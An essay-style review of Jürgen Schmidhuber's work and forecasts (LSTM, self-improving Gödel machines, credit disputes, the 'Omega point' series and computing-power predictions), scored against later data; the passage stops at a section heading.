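# Jürgen Schmidhuber's forecasts of superhuman AI and an "Omega point" around 2040

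## Who is Jürgen Schmidhuber, and did his early work anticipate today's AI?

Jürgen Schmidhuber, born in 1963, is a German computer scientist who works on machine learning. He is best known for Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM), a neural network that he and Sepp Hochreiter published in 1997 and that was later used in much of the world's speech recognition and machine translation. For more than twenty years he has also forecast that machines will overtake humans within decades, and that history is speeding up toward an "Omega point" around 2040, when the intervals between major events would shrink to zero. He also says that much of present-day AI descends from work he did in Munich around 1990. That claim can make his forecasts seem more credible, since someone who developed today's methods thirty years early would seem well placed to predict the next thirty years.

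Schmidhuber took his first degree at the Technical University of Munich in 1987 and his doctorate in 1991, according to *Jürgen Schmidhuber*, Synced's report on a talk he gave in Beijing in 2017. He has been scientific director of IDSIA, an AI institute in Lugano, Switzerland, since 1995, according to the German magazine chrismon (2019). He also holds a post at KAUST, the King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, and co-founded a company, Nnaisense. The Tokyo company Sakana AI announced in *The Next Frontier* (24 September 2026) that he would become its chief scientific adviser alongside these posts and help guide its new lab for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own ability to improve itself. He therefore now has a professional stake in the prospect of self-improving machines, and Sakana AI has a stake in the claim that he founded the field.

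### Neural networks and LSTM

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit multiplies the signals it receives by the weights of their connections, adds them up, and passes on some function of the sum. A training algorithm sets the weights. It compares the network's output with the desired one, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. The standard method for this calculation is backpropagation, which sends an error signal backwards through the network from the output.

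In a recurrent network the units also feed their activity back into the network at the next time step, which gives it a memory of earlier words or sounds. Such a network can in principle compute anything a laptop can, but the recurrent networks of the 1980s could not connect events that lay far apart. Hochreiter, Schmidhuber's first student, explained why in his 1991 diploma thesis. Training multiplies the error signal by some factor at every step back in time, and learning fails if the signal shrinks or grows too much. Over a hundred steps, a factor of 0.9 leaves about 0.003% of the signal, while a factor of 1.1 makes it grow almost 14,000-fold.

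LSTM adds memory cells that the error can pass through without shrinking or growing, and gates, small units that learn when to let information in and out. Work with Felix Gers in 1999–2000 added the gate that lets a cell forget. One test used strings of the form aⁿbⁿcⁿ, meaning some number of a's followed by the same number of b's and then of c's. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber's 2006 survey, reports that an LSTM network trained on strings with n up to 10 could then handle n up to 1,000, which showed that it had learned to count.

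Reviewers turned down the first LSTM paper in 1995. Schmidhuber (2019) recounts in *Deep Learning* that by 2016 LSTM took up more than a quarter of the computing power Google's data centres used to run trained networks, and that by 2017 Facebook used it for over 30 billion translations a week. He is generous about Hochreiter's part, and ranks Hochreiter's 1991 thesis among the most important documents in the history of machine learning.

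### Machines that rewrite themselves

Schmidhuber's other long-standing interest is self-improvement. The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", but he offered no algorithm, as Schmidhuber did in his 1987 diploma thesis. The thesis started from the view that no small set of algorithms captures what learning is, so a machine should acquire its own ways of learning. It used genetic programming, which breeds computer programs by varying them, testing them and keeping the better ones. Schmidhuber applied the method to itself, so that programs at a second level bred better methods for breeding the first, programs at a third level bred better methods for breeding the second, and so on.

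In slides for a talk, Schmidhuber (2017) called the thesis the "first concrete design of recursively self-improving AI". That claim depends heavily on the word "concrete". Nichael Cramer had published on evolving simple programs in 1985, and Schmidhuber's own claim about genetic programming covers only programs of unlimited size in a universal language. Still, the thesis gave a worked-out procedure, which Good had not done, and there is no obvious rival from before 1987.

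Schmidhuber (2026) describes his later work in *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*. In 1992 he introduced recurrent networks that could, at least in theory, run and change their own learning rule. In 1994 he proposed an agent with a single life and no resets, whose policy included instructions for changing itself. A bookkeeping procedure later undid any changes that were not followed by the agent gaining reward faster. He reports that this worked well in experiments, at a time when the same computation cost about 100,000 times more than it does today.

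The Gödel machine is the most ambitious of these designs. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that runs an ordinary problem solver, which may be quite poor, alongside a proof searcher. The proof searcher starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the known properties of the environment, the program's own code and a utility function, which is a formula for the reward the machine can expect over its remaining life. It generates candidate rewrites of the code and tries to prove, for each one, that switching to it now yields more utility than leaving the code alone. When a proof succeeds, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

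If the machine leaves its code alone, it can still keep searching and find something better later. A rewrite proven better than leaving the code alone is therefore also better than waiting, and Schmidhuber concludes that each change is globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the machine's resources. However, Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove, so the machine must pass over some useful rewrites because it cannot prove they are useful. With limited time and memory, it must pass over many more. Schmidhuber stated both limits himself, and in 2006 he wrote that no practical implementation existed.

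Sakana AI credits Schmidhuber's vision with directly shaping its Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code. That is evidence of his influence, though the company has a reason to claim the connection. The Darwin version drops the proofs required by his 2003 design and instead tests a rewrite on programming tasks to see whether the score goes up. This is closer to his evolutionary approach of 1987 than to the 2003 design.

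### Where the forecasts are

Schmidhuber scattered his predictions over technical papers, a web page and interviews. The main documents are these:

- 2001: Schmidhuber (2001), a web text on raw computing power, gives dates for hardware.
- 2003: a survey of theoretical AI ends with his pattern of ever-faster breakthroughs in computing and an Omega point around 2040.
- 2006: Schmidhuber (2007), in *2006*, written for a conference on AI's fiftieth birthday, looks 25 years ahead.
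- 2006: *New Millennium AI* extends the pattern to 40,000 years of human history.
- 2011: *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* has brief answers on self-improvement and extinction.
- 2012: Schmidhuber (2012) updates the *New Millennium* text.
- 2014/2022: Schmidhuber (2022), in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, ends with the wider history of the universe, the setting for a pattern he dates to 2014.
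- 2017: The Hindu's *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017) reports his expectation of machines smarter than humans within two decades.

Nothing on this list comes from the 1990s. A brief web search found no text from that decade in which he puts a date on superhuman AI, though his technical papers may contain one. He later told The Nomad Magazine that "ever since the 1970s" he had been predicting something of the kind within his lifetime. He was sixteen when that decade ended. In the 2017 talk, he also recalled wanting as a boy to build something smarter than himself and then retire, but that ambition has no date to check. His forecasts can therefore be scored only from the early 2000s onward.

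### Who had which idea first

The documents from 1987 to 1991 bearing on priority are real, but what they show depends on the question. A person can have an idea, make it work at scale, influence those who do, or predict beforehand that it will succeed. In his histories, Schmidhuber argues mostly about who had the idea, while only the prediction counts toward a forecasting record.

In 1990, Schmidhuber wanted to build a machine that explores out of curiosity, so he set two neural networks against each other. A controller produces actions, and a world model predicts how the environment will respond. The model learns to reduce its prediction error, while the controller learns to choose actions that increase it, so the controller keeps seeking out whatever the model cannot yet predict. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator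 makes images, such as pictures of faces, and a discriminator tries to tell them from photographs. Schmidhuber argues that a GAN is a special case of his 1990 scheme in which trials are very short and the environment returns only 1 or 0, depending on whether the output belongs to a given set.

Both schemes use a minimax game, in which one network's loss is the other's gain, but the reduction treats most of what was new in 2014 as a choice of environment. The curiosity scheme does not specify that the thing to be predicted should be whether an image is a real photograph, and that choice turned a method of exploration into a method of producing pictures. In their paper, Goodfellow and colleagues addressed a different ancestor, Schmidhuber's 1991 "predictability minimization", in which one network tries to predict each unit of another from the remaining units. They replied that the contest there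 only assists some other training goal, whereas in a GAN it is the whole of the training; that the networks compete over different things; and that a GAN seeks the equilibrium of a game instead of the minimum of one function. This answers the 1991 comparison fairly well but does not address the 1990 one, on which Schmidhuber has since rested his case.

His claim about pre-training concerns the "P" in GPT. In 1991 he stacked recurrent networks so that each predicted its next input and passed up only the inputs it had failed to predict. The top of the stack therefore received a much shorter sequence, which ordinary supervised training could learn from. By 1993 the method had solved tasks that needed more than 1,000 successive computational steps. Today's language models also begin by predicting the next item in a sequence without human labels, and learn particular tasks afterwards. The resemblance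 is real but loose, because today's models use one large network that doesn't filter out predictable inputs, and pre-training gives them broad knowledge of text rather than a shorter sequence.

### Fast weights and the Transformer

The strongest of the claims, because anyone can check it with a pencil, concerns the Transformer, the architecture that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that underlies today's large language models. In March 1991 Schmidhuber published what he now calls fast weight programmers. (Christoph von der Malsburg and others had introduced rapidly changing weights in 1981, as Schmidhuber acknowledges.) A slow network, trained in the usual way, reads a sequence and writes into the weights W of a second, fast network as it goes. In modern notation the slow network produces at each step a key k(t), which works like an address, and a value v(t), the content to store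 there. It then adds their outer product to the weights:

W(t) = W(t−1) + v(t)k(t)ᵀ

If W starts at zero, then after t steps it is simply the sum of all the products v(i)k(i)ᵀ. To read the memory, multiply it by a query q:

W(t)q = Σᵢ v(i) (k(i)ᵀq)

The bracket is a single number that measures how well the query matches the i-th key. So the output is the sum of all stored values, each weighted by its key's match with the query. This is attention, the central operation of a Transformer, except that a Transformer first applies a function called softmax to the matches. Softmax raises e to the power of each match and divides each result by their sum, so the weights are positive and add up to one.

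Three stored items with keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7) show the difference. The query (10, 0) is meant to retrieve the first. Its matches with the keys are 10, 0 and 7, so the 1991 rule returns ten times the first value plus seven times the third, which badly contaminates the answer. A longer query does not help, because the third match is still 0.7 times the first. Softmax turns the same matches into weights of about 0.95, 0.00 and 0.05, so the first value comes out nearly clean. However, a standard Transformer must keep every key and value and compare each new query with all of them, so its work grows with the square of the text's length, whereas the fast weight matrix stays the same size however long the text is.

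Besides adding softmax, the 2017 design computes keys, values and queries as learned projections of the same input, runs several such attention operations side by side, stacks them in many layers and marks the position of each word. Most importantly, it drops step-by-step recurrence, so graphics chips can process all the words of a training text at once, which made it practical to train on enormous amounts of text. Schmidhuber mentions the projection and the softmax, and describes the 1991 system as a Transformer with "linearized self-attention", apart from normalisation. That description is accurate for the attention operation but overstates the similarity between the full architectures.

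### The quarrel over credit

Schmidhuber has pressed such points for years, on behalf of others as well as himself. His *Annotated History* credits Seppo Linnainmaa with backpropagation (1970), Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa with the first deep learning (1965) and Shun-Ichi Amari with what others call the Hopfield network (1972), and it accuses better-known researchers of republishing old ideas without citation. Geoffrey Hinton, one of its main targets, answered in an online discussion in 2020 that he had never claimed to have invented backpropagation. He did claim to have shown clearly that it could learn interesting internal representations, which made it popular. Yann LeCun more bluntly told The New York Times in 2016 that Schmidhuber was obsessed with recognition and kept claiming credit he did not deserve.

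LeCun's remark is about Schmidhuber's character and doesn't establish who came first. Hinton's reply is more useful because he distinguishes inventing a method from showing the field what it is good for. Schmidhuber partly agrees, granting that experiments by David Rumelhart and colleagues, including Hinton, demonstrated useful representations in 1985. Schmidhuber's own work on LSTM meets the same standard, since he and his students took it from a thesis to use in phones. His lab also had influence through its students. Schmidhuber points out that Daan Wierstra, DeepMind's first employee, was his doctoral student, and that Shane Legg, one of the company's co-founders, was a doctoral student in his lab. It is much harder to trace how his 1990–91 papers on adversarial networks and fast weights influenced later systems, and being first does not establish that they did.

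Being first also doesn't show that he expected these particular ideas to win. The technical sections of *New Millennium AI* (2006) focused on universal problem solvers, such as the Gödel machine, and on recurrent networks, which did prove successful over the following decade. It is harder to argue that he expected pre-training to win. In 2010 his team set a record on handwritten digits with deep networks trained by plain backpropagation, and he still presents this as proof that important applications "do not at all require unsupervised pre-training". Within ten years of that result, a form of unsupervised pre-training was the standard first step in building a language model.

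## Is history accelerating toward an Omega point around 2040?

Schmidhuber's date of 2040 comes from lists of historical turning points. He noticed that the gaps between turning points seemed to shrink by a constant factor, and he extended the pattern until the gaps reached zero. He has drawn up three lists, each reaching further back than the last, and all three give about the same year.

The idea of such an end point is older than the lists. Schmidhuber took the name from Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist who used "Omega" a century ago for the point where humanity would reach its next level. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology that seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race", a passage Sandberg quotes in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. Vernor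 Vinge, a novelist and computer scientist, popularised the term "technological singularity" in 1993, arguing that Good's intelligence explosion would bring advances at ever shorter intervals. The inventor Ray Kurzweil supported a similar claim in 2005 with charts of past paradigm shifts.

Vinge proposed a cause of future acceleration, while Kurzweil and Schmidhuber looked for signs of acceleration in the past. Sandberg points out that historical data of this kind probably cannot support or refute an intelligence explosion. Vinge could therefore be right even if every list of turning points were worthless as evidence.

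### The computer series

In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber (2003) chose four great moments in computing: Wilhelm Schickard's mechanical calculator (1623), Charles Babbage's concept of a programmable computer (1834–1840), the theory of Gödel and Turing together with Konrad Zuse's first working programmable computer (1931–1941), and Tim Berners-Lee's World Wide Web (1990). The gaps are roughly 200, 100 and 50 years, so he expected the next "radical change" 25 years after the Web, by 2015.

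Gaps that keep halving never run out, but their total is finite. After a gap of g years, the gaps still to come add up to

g/2 + g/4 + g/8 + … = g

because each step covers half of the remaining distance. The end therefore lies one full gap beyond the latest event. A gap of 50 years before 1990 gives 2040, with steps in 2015, 2027 or 2028, 2034 and so on.

That result depends on rounding. If the third breakthrough is Gödel's 1931 paper, the last gap is 59 years and the series ends in 2049. If it is Zuse's 1941 computer, the gap is 49 years and the series ends in 2039. Earlier pairs of events give a wider spread. Babbage in 1840 and Gödel in 1931 imply an end in 2022, while Schickard in 1623 and Babbage in 1840 imply an end in 2057.

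The halving also depends on Schmidhuber leaving out the transistor and the microchip, because he considers faster switches predictable, incremental progress. That is defensible, but a historian of hardware could just as reasonably include both inventions, and the fifty-year gap would then disappear.

### The lifetime series

In 2006 Schmidhuber extended the pattern to all of modern human history. He took 80 years as one lifetime and placed the turning points at 2040 − 80 × 2ⁿ, starting with n = 9.

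| Years before 2040 | Date | What he lists there |
|---|---|---|
| 40,960 | about 38,900 BC | Modern humans start to spread from Africa |
| 20,480 | about 18,400 BC | Bow and arrow |
| 10,240 | about 8200 BC | Agriculture, first permanent settlements |
| 5,120 | about 3100 BC | Writing, first high civilisations |
| 2,560 | about 520 BC | Greek science and democracy, major Asian religions |
| 1,280 | 760 | Printing in China, spread of Islamic science |
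| 640 | 1400 | Mongol Empire, guns, Western printing, Reformation |
| 320 | 1720 | Enlightenment, first steam engines |
| 160 | 1880 | Combustion engines, electricity, germ theory |
| 80 | 1960 | Spacecraft, commercial computers, population explosion |
| 40 | 2000 | Personal computers and the Web |
| 20 | 2020 | Only faster computers |
| 10 | 2030 | Only a question about Gödel machines |

Schmidhuber asked readers to allow each date an error of "not much more than 10 percent", which means 10 percent of its distance from 2040. That is about 4,000 years for the first entry and four years for the entry for 2000.

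The series is absurd if taken literally, because the twelfth step after 2030 would fall less than a day before Omega, with further revolutions following within hours. Schmidhuber does not seem to expect this. In 2022 he wrote that time would not stop with Omega, and that perhaps only human-dominated history would end.

### The quarter series

The third list, which Schmidhuber dates to 2014, starts at the Big Bang, 13.8 billion years ago, and divides the time left until 2040 by four at each step. He places the origin of life at the first division, 3.45 billion years before 2040. The next divisions fall about 860 million years before 2040 (mobile, animal-like life), 216 million (mammals), 54 million (primates), 13 million (hominids), 3.4 million (stone tools), 840,000 (controlled fire) and 210,000 (anatomically modern humans).

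The later steps fall about 53,000 years before 2040 (behaviourally modern humans start to colonise the world), 13,000 (agriculture), 3,300 (population growth in the Iron Age), 820 (guns in China), 206 (the industrial revolution) and 51 (1989). He groups the Web and the end of the Cold War with his own work of 1990–91 in Munich at the 1989 step. One more division leaves 13 years, which gives 2027, though he calls it "more or less the year 2030".

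Schmidhuber says that earlier patterns of this kind covered millennia at most. But in 2002 Theodore Modis had published a list of turning points that began with the Big Bang. Sandberg reports that Modis fitted an S-shaped curve to them, which put the present about halfway through the growth of complexity, and that Kurzweil replotted the same data as a rate of change that doubles every decade.

### How well do the dates fit?

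Some entries hold up better than others. The oldest known stone tools, from Lomekwi in Kenya, are about 3.3 million years old, close to the 3.4 million of the quarter series. But archaeologists have found points, probably arrowheads, at Sibudu Cave in South Africa that are more than 60,000 years old. That is about three times the age the lifetime series gives for the bow, and it would put the bow before the first entry on the list. They reported these finds after 2006, so Schmidhuber could not have known of them, but any list of "firsts" has this weakness because further digging tends to push the dates back.

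The quarter series places anatomically modern humans at 210,000 years ago, or at most about 232,000 allowing for a 10 percent error. Fossils from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, which many specialists assign to early *Homo sapiens*, are about 300,000 years old. But Schmidhuber writes that modern humans "became prominent" 210,000 years ago, and a fossil's age can't disprove that.

The two lists are also inconsistent. From 53,000 years ago onward, every date in the quarter series lies about 1.29 times as far from 2040 as a date in the lifetime series. Error bars of 10 percent allow a ratio of at most 1.1/0.9, or 1.22, so an event that fits one list cannot fit the other. Yet Schmidhuber uses several of the same events in both. Agriculture appears 10,240 years before 2040 in the lifetime series and about 13,160 in the quarter series. The dates for the spread of modern humans, the invention of guns and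 the arrival of the Web conflict in the same way.

A loose fit is also easy to get by chance. In the lifetime series, each date is twice as far from 2040 as the next, and error bars of 10 percent cover about 29 percent of the interval between consecutive dates on a logarithmic scale. If five important events fell at random in each interval, at least one would land within an error bar about 82 percent of the time. There are far more than five candidates in history, and Schmidhuber often lists several events for one date. His entry for 1400, for example, ranges from the thirteenth-century Mongol Empire to the sixteenth-century Reformation.

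He reports that he also tried thirds, fifths and "harmonic proportions", and that only quarters seemed to work. This weakens the evidence, though he presents it as a puzzle about history. If five rules each have a one-in-five chance of seeming to fit, the chance that at least one of them does is about two in three, so finding one is not very surprising. A fair test would fix the rule first and then apply it to milestones chosen by people who did not know it.

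The switch from halves to quarters shows how much freedom Schmidhuber had in constructing the series. In his January 2012 talk *When creative machines overtake man*, Schmidhuber (2012) divided the 40,000 years of the lifetime series by four at each step instead of two, which removed every second entry. The removed entries included the bow and arrow, the step at 2020, and writing, which he had called "the most important invention of recorded history" six years earlier.

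Billions of years of history also do little to determine the end date. If Omega were 2100, the last steps of the quarter series would fall around 1190 BC, 1278, 1894 and 2049. The Iron Age, Chinese guns and the spread of electricity would fit the first three dates well, and the fourth would lie in the future. A shift of sixty years is too small to detect among older events, whose dates are uncertain by thousands or millions of years. The choice of 2040 therefore rests on a few recent events, whose long-term importance is hardest to judge.

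### What he said against his own pattern

Schmidhuber saw much of this himself. In 2003 he called the computer series a "very naive and speculative guess driven by wishful thinking". In *New Millennium AI* (2006) he wrote that he was very interested in witnessing the Omega point and, having been born in 1963, should perhaps not expect to live long past 2040. He acknowledged that this might lead him to find patterns that suited his wishes and ignore others.

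Schmidhuber thought the same suspicion applied to Kurzweil. Kurzweil had used several historians' lists, but the historians were all contemporaries and presumably shared a bias toward their own time. Schmidhuber then imagined a historian writing in 1525. Western printing had arrived around 1444, Columbus had reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation had begun about 24 years after that. By the same halving rule, that historian would have expected history to end around 1540.

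His last objection is that people and history books may give equal space to periods that double in length as they recede, so that the period between two and four lifetimes ago gets about as much space as the one between four and eight. Important events would then seem to crowd toward the present in any century, whatever had happened. He suggested this might explain why every age has had people who say the end is near. If he is right, a list of important events made in 2100 should converge on some date in the twenty-second century.

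Schmidhuber gave these warnings less prominence over time. His other essay of 2006 kept the points about his age and about memory but left out the historian of 1525, referring readers to the fuller text. He still raised the question about memory in print in 2012, but in his talk that January he mentioned neither his age nor memory, so the audience did not hear his good explanation of why the pattern might be an illusion. He joked that prediction is difficult, and told them that agriculture, the religions and philosophies of antiquity, and the Renaissance each came "precisely" where the pattern required. The *Annotated History* of 2022 tells readers to take the pattern "with a grain of salt" and gives a reference.

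### Convergence dates from measured quantities

Populations and economic output are better material than turning points, because nobody has to decide which events were important. The best-known example is a 1960 paper in *Science* by the physicist Heinz von Foerster with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population covering about two thousand years. In simplified form it is

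N(t) = C / (T − t)

where N is the population, C a constant and T the date at which the population would become infinite. Each time the years left until T halve, the population doubles, so the arithmetic is that of the lifetime series applied to a count of people. As Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, explains, the population was doubling about every 30 years in 1960, and on this curve it would have doubled every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. T was Friday, 13 November 2026.

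That day has passed with a little over eight billion people alive, so the extrapolation failed. The exact date was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the paper gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster never believed in the catastrophe and expected social or ecological limits to act as a kind of "people-stat".

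Unlike Schmidhuber's lists, the curve has a mechanism behind it. Hart (2026), in *News just in*, points to human ingenuity, which bacteria in a dish lack. More people produce more inventions, which in turn feed more people. If population growth is proportional to the square of the population, the population follows the curve above. This feedback ended when prosperity stopped producing larger families. Sandberg notes that the population has departed from the curve since 1970, while Shendruk finds the formula about right until the 1990s. The two dates are compatible, since the population could stay near the curve for a while after growth had begun to slow.

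In 2020 David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fitted a related model to estimates of world output over twelve thousand years. It included random shocks, so it gave a range of futures instead of a single path, and its median date for infinite output was 2047. Roodman did not take the infinity literally. He also found that growth in recent decades had been slower than the model predicted, which is how von Foerster's curve began to fail. The loop could start again if machines can do the work of inventors, because extra output could then pay for more machines without anyone having more children. However, this argument about AI does not depend on Schmidhuber's list.

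Whether history appears to converge on a date depends as much on the choice of curve as on the data. Sandberg describes how the economist Robin Hanson fitted two million years of world output with three periods of steady exponential growth, for hunting, farming and industry. Output doubled every 224,000 years in the first, every 909 in the second and every 6.3 in the third. Hanson's model allows another jump in the growth rate this century, but it has no date when the intervals shrink to zero. Other models in Sandberg's review do have such dates, in 2053 and 2080. The 2053 date comes from Gerald Hawkins, who used the same factor of four before Schmidhuber did and fitted his model to five data points.

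Acceleration is easier to defend than convergence on an Omega point. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* examines six historical series for data storage, bandwidth and computing speed, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. The statistics for all six rule out growth at a constant percentage rate and are compatible with shrinking doubling times. The paper also raises doubts about whether such trends can last.

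### The steps of 2015 and 2020

Schmidhuber gave no test for what would count as a "radical change" by 2015, but in 2003 he was confident that the upheaval, "if any", would involve universal learning algorithms and an optimal search through possible programs, as in his Gödel machine. He contrasted this with feedforward neural networks, a traditional method he considered limited, in which signals run one way from input to output.

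The big change in computing around 2015 was the rise of deep learning. A feedforward network won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012, the program AlphaGo beat a leading Go champion in 2016, and the Transformer followed in 2017. These systems learned by gradually adjusting their weights, and none of them searched for proofs that its own changes were useful, so Schmidhuber was wrong about the kind of change. He deserves only a little credit for the timing, because if he had predicted a big change in 2007, the smartphone would have fit just as well.

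The step at 2020 is even harder to score. Schmidhuber attached only a forecast of computing power to it, which can be checked separately. Anyone can now propose the pandemic or the large language model GPT-3 as the missing event, but he named neither beforehand. His later list complicates the choice further, because the quarter series has no step between 1989 and 2027. If the rise of deep learning or the release of ChatGPT in 2022 was a turning point on the scale of the earlier ones, that series does not include it.

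## How have his dates for computing power and superhuman AI held up?

Schmidhuber's forecasts about computers and AI are easier to check than his patterns in history, because several give both a quantity and a year. The clearest are in his 2006 essay on the next 25 years. In it he mostly made what he called "trivial" predictions, which extend current trends, rather than nontrivial ones, which most people will not believe until they come true.

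### Computing power

Schmidhuber wrote in that essay that hardware had lately become about 1,000 times faster per euro each decade, and that computers would keep up this pace. By common estimates, the supercomputers of 2006 had about 1 percent of the raw computing power of a human brain. He expected those of 2031 to be at least a million times faster, which would give them 10,000 "brain powers". A million-fold increase over 25 years requires a factor of only 250 per decade, while a factor of 1,000 per decade would produce an increase of about 32 million times.

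The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve a large set of linear equations. IBM's BlueGene/L led it in November 2006 at 280.6 trillion operations per second, according to TOP500's *November 2006* (2006). Twenty years later the leader is LineShine, in Shenzhen, at 2.198 billion billion, as Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports. The ratio is

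2.198 × 10¹⁸ / 2.806 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 7,800

or about 88 per decade. At 250 per decade it would have been 63,000, and at 1,000 per decade a million. If BlueGene/L had 1 percent of a brain's power, LineShine has 78 brain powers, and the leader of 2031 would have to be another 128 times faster to reach 10,000.

Supercomputers no longer get most of the best hardware, though. Shilov (2026) notes in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* that the November 2026 list has only 27 new systems, the fewest in its history, while AI data centres take the new chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI hardware equals more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100 chips and that the amount added each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to a Chinese news report by 翁 (2026), *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*. A decade of growth at that pace would multiply the quarterly additions by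 more than 9,000.

AI chips get much of their speed from less precise arithmetic, which is sufficient for neural networks. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers but only 67 trillion on 64-bit numbers, which the TOP500 score uses (TOP500, 2026). In July 2025 Elon Musk said that xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis had 230,000 chips running, all of them H100s or newer. Their combined peak speed is at least 8,000 of Schmidhuber's brain powers at 16-bit precision, six years before his deadline, and roughly 500 at 64-bit. His essay doesn't specify the precision. The 2031 forecast will therefore probably come true for AI clusters but not for the kind of supercomputer he was writing about.

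The clusters grew so large mainly because their owners spent more, whereas the trend he extended was in speed per euro. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI examined 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found that speed per dollar doubled about every two and a half years, a factor of 16 per decade. List prices give a similar result. Nvidia's top gaming card of November 2006 did about 0.35 trillion 32-bit operations per second for $599, and its top card of January 2025 did about 105 trillion for $1,999. Speed per dollar therefore rose about 90-fold in eighteen years, or 12-fold per decade. Counting the newer card's fast 16-bit mode raises the increase to about 25-fold per decade, a fortieth of what he forecast.

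Schmidhuber later used a lower rate without drawing attention to the change. In 2015 he expected computers in 2035 to be more than 10,000 times faster at the same price, or 100 times faster per decade, according to FastML's *Juergen Schmidhuber's answers from the Reddit AMA*. In 2017 he gave the same rate in BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, saying that computing had become ten times cheaper every five years since 1941. In September 2026 he said that computing in 1987 had cost 100 million times as much as it does today, which works out to a factor of about 110 per decade.

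Processor speed grows by a factor of 100 in ten years if it doubles every eighteen months, and by a factor of 1,000 if it doubles every twelve. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that processor speed doubled every eighteen months, though the latest data suggested a time as short as twelve. In 2006 Schmidhuber seems to have extrapolated from an unusually fast stretch of the trend.

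The slower rate also pushed back other dates. In 2015 he thought a network with as many connections as a brain (about a thousand trillion) might become affordable after "another decade of hardware development or so". Two years later he gave 2041 as the date for a network a tenth that size. The same rate underlies his claim, quoted in the undated *Interview with Jürgen Schmidhuber*, that an AI data centre worth $500 billion today will be worth $50 billion in five years. If speed per dollar grows 16-fold per decade, the same computing power would still cost about $125 billion.

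### Has the computer overtaken the brain?

Schmidhuber forecast that by about 2020 many computers would have "substantially more raw computing power than human brains". Whether this came true depends on how much computing a brain does, and he has given very different figures. His 2006 essay implies 2.8 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, a hundred times the speed of BlueGene/L. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* (2011), he called "a few trillion instructions per second" roughly one brain power. In *Falling Walls* (Scientific American, 2017), he wrote that ten billion brains together probably cannot exceed 10³⁰ meaningful operations per second, which allows each brain up to 10²⁰. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated 10¹⁴, and Bostrom took 10¹⁷ as an upper bound.

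| Estimate | Operations per second | Computers above it at the end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidhuber, 2011 | a few times 10¹² | New games consoles |
| Moravec | 10¹⁴ | Every machine on the TOP500 list |
| Schmidhuber, 2006 (implied) | 2.8 × 10¹⁶ | Eight machines on the list |
| Bostrom, upper bound | 10¹⁷ | Two |
| Schmidhuber, 2017 (upper limit) | 10²⁰ | None |

His own figures differ by a factor of about 30 million. By the figure he was using when he made the forecast, eight machines qualified, which is hardly "many". A cluster of a hundred Nvidia A100 chips, new that year, would also have qualified in 16-bit arithmetic.

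He also expected even cheap devices to have the computing power of many brains by 2031. This forecast will almost certainly fail on the 2006 figure, because the $1,999 card of 2025 has only about 1.5 percent of a brain's computing power in its 16-bit mode.

### General problem-solvers by 2031

His 2006 forecast about software has held up much better. Schmidhuber expected "rather general artificial problem-solvers" that would exceed most if not all humans "in many domains of commercial interest". He called this forecast trivial too, because so many experts would agree with it. Stronger forecasts had less support. When the organisers of a Dartmouth conference that year asked participants when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41 percent of those who answered said in more than fifty years and another 41 percent said never.

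Five years before the deadline, programming already comes close to his description. *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that its developers use AI to write more than 80 percent of the code for its AI systems. Research is moving in the same direction. *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* (Sakana AI, 2026) describes a system that generates ideas, runs experiments and writes up the papers. It also describes an agent that outperformed 804 human specialists in heuristics, which are methods for finding good solutions to problems too large to solve exactly. Sakana AI is describing its own products, but outperforming 804 specialists is a stricter test than outperforming most humans.

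The main evidence on the other side is that AI is still unreliable. Schlak writes that Anthropic's developers must check the AI's code line by line because the AI too often invents something that doesn't work. Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral dissertation at Stanford on self-improving AI, told Schlak that humans still decide which part of the code an AI should improve. These problems seriously limit how far a machine can be left to work alone. They are weaker evidence against the 2006 forecast, which compares machines with most humans, because most humans cannot program at all.

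The forecast is weakest in factories. In 2006, Schmidhuber gave factory work as one example of where faster hardware would make many recognition and control tasks easy "without even fundamentally changing the algorithms", including tasks that humans still did instead of robots. There has been progress, but much of it is still in the laboratory. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 463*, describes Nvidia software that lets physical robots run their own cycle of experiments, and calls it a crude self-improvement loop. Schmidhuber told Schlak in July 2026 that things will get exciting when AI "leaves the world behind the screens".

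### The methods he expected

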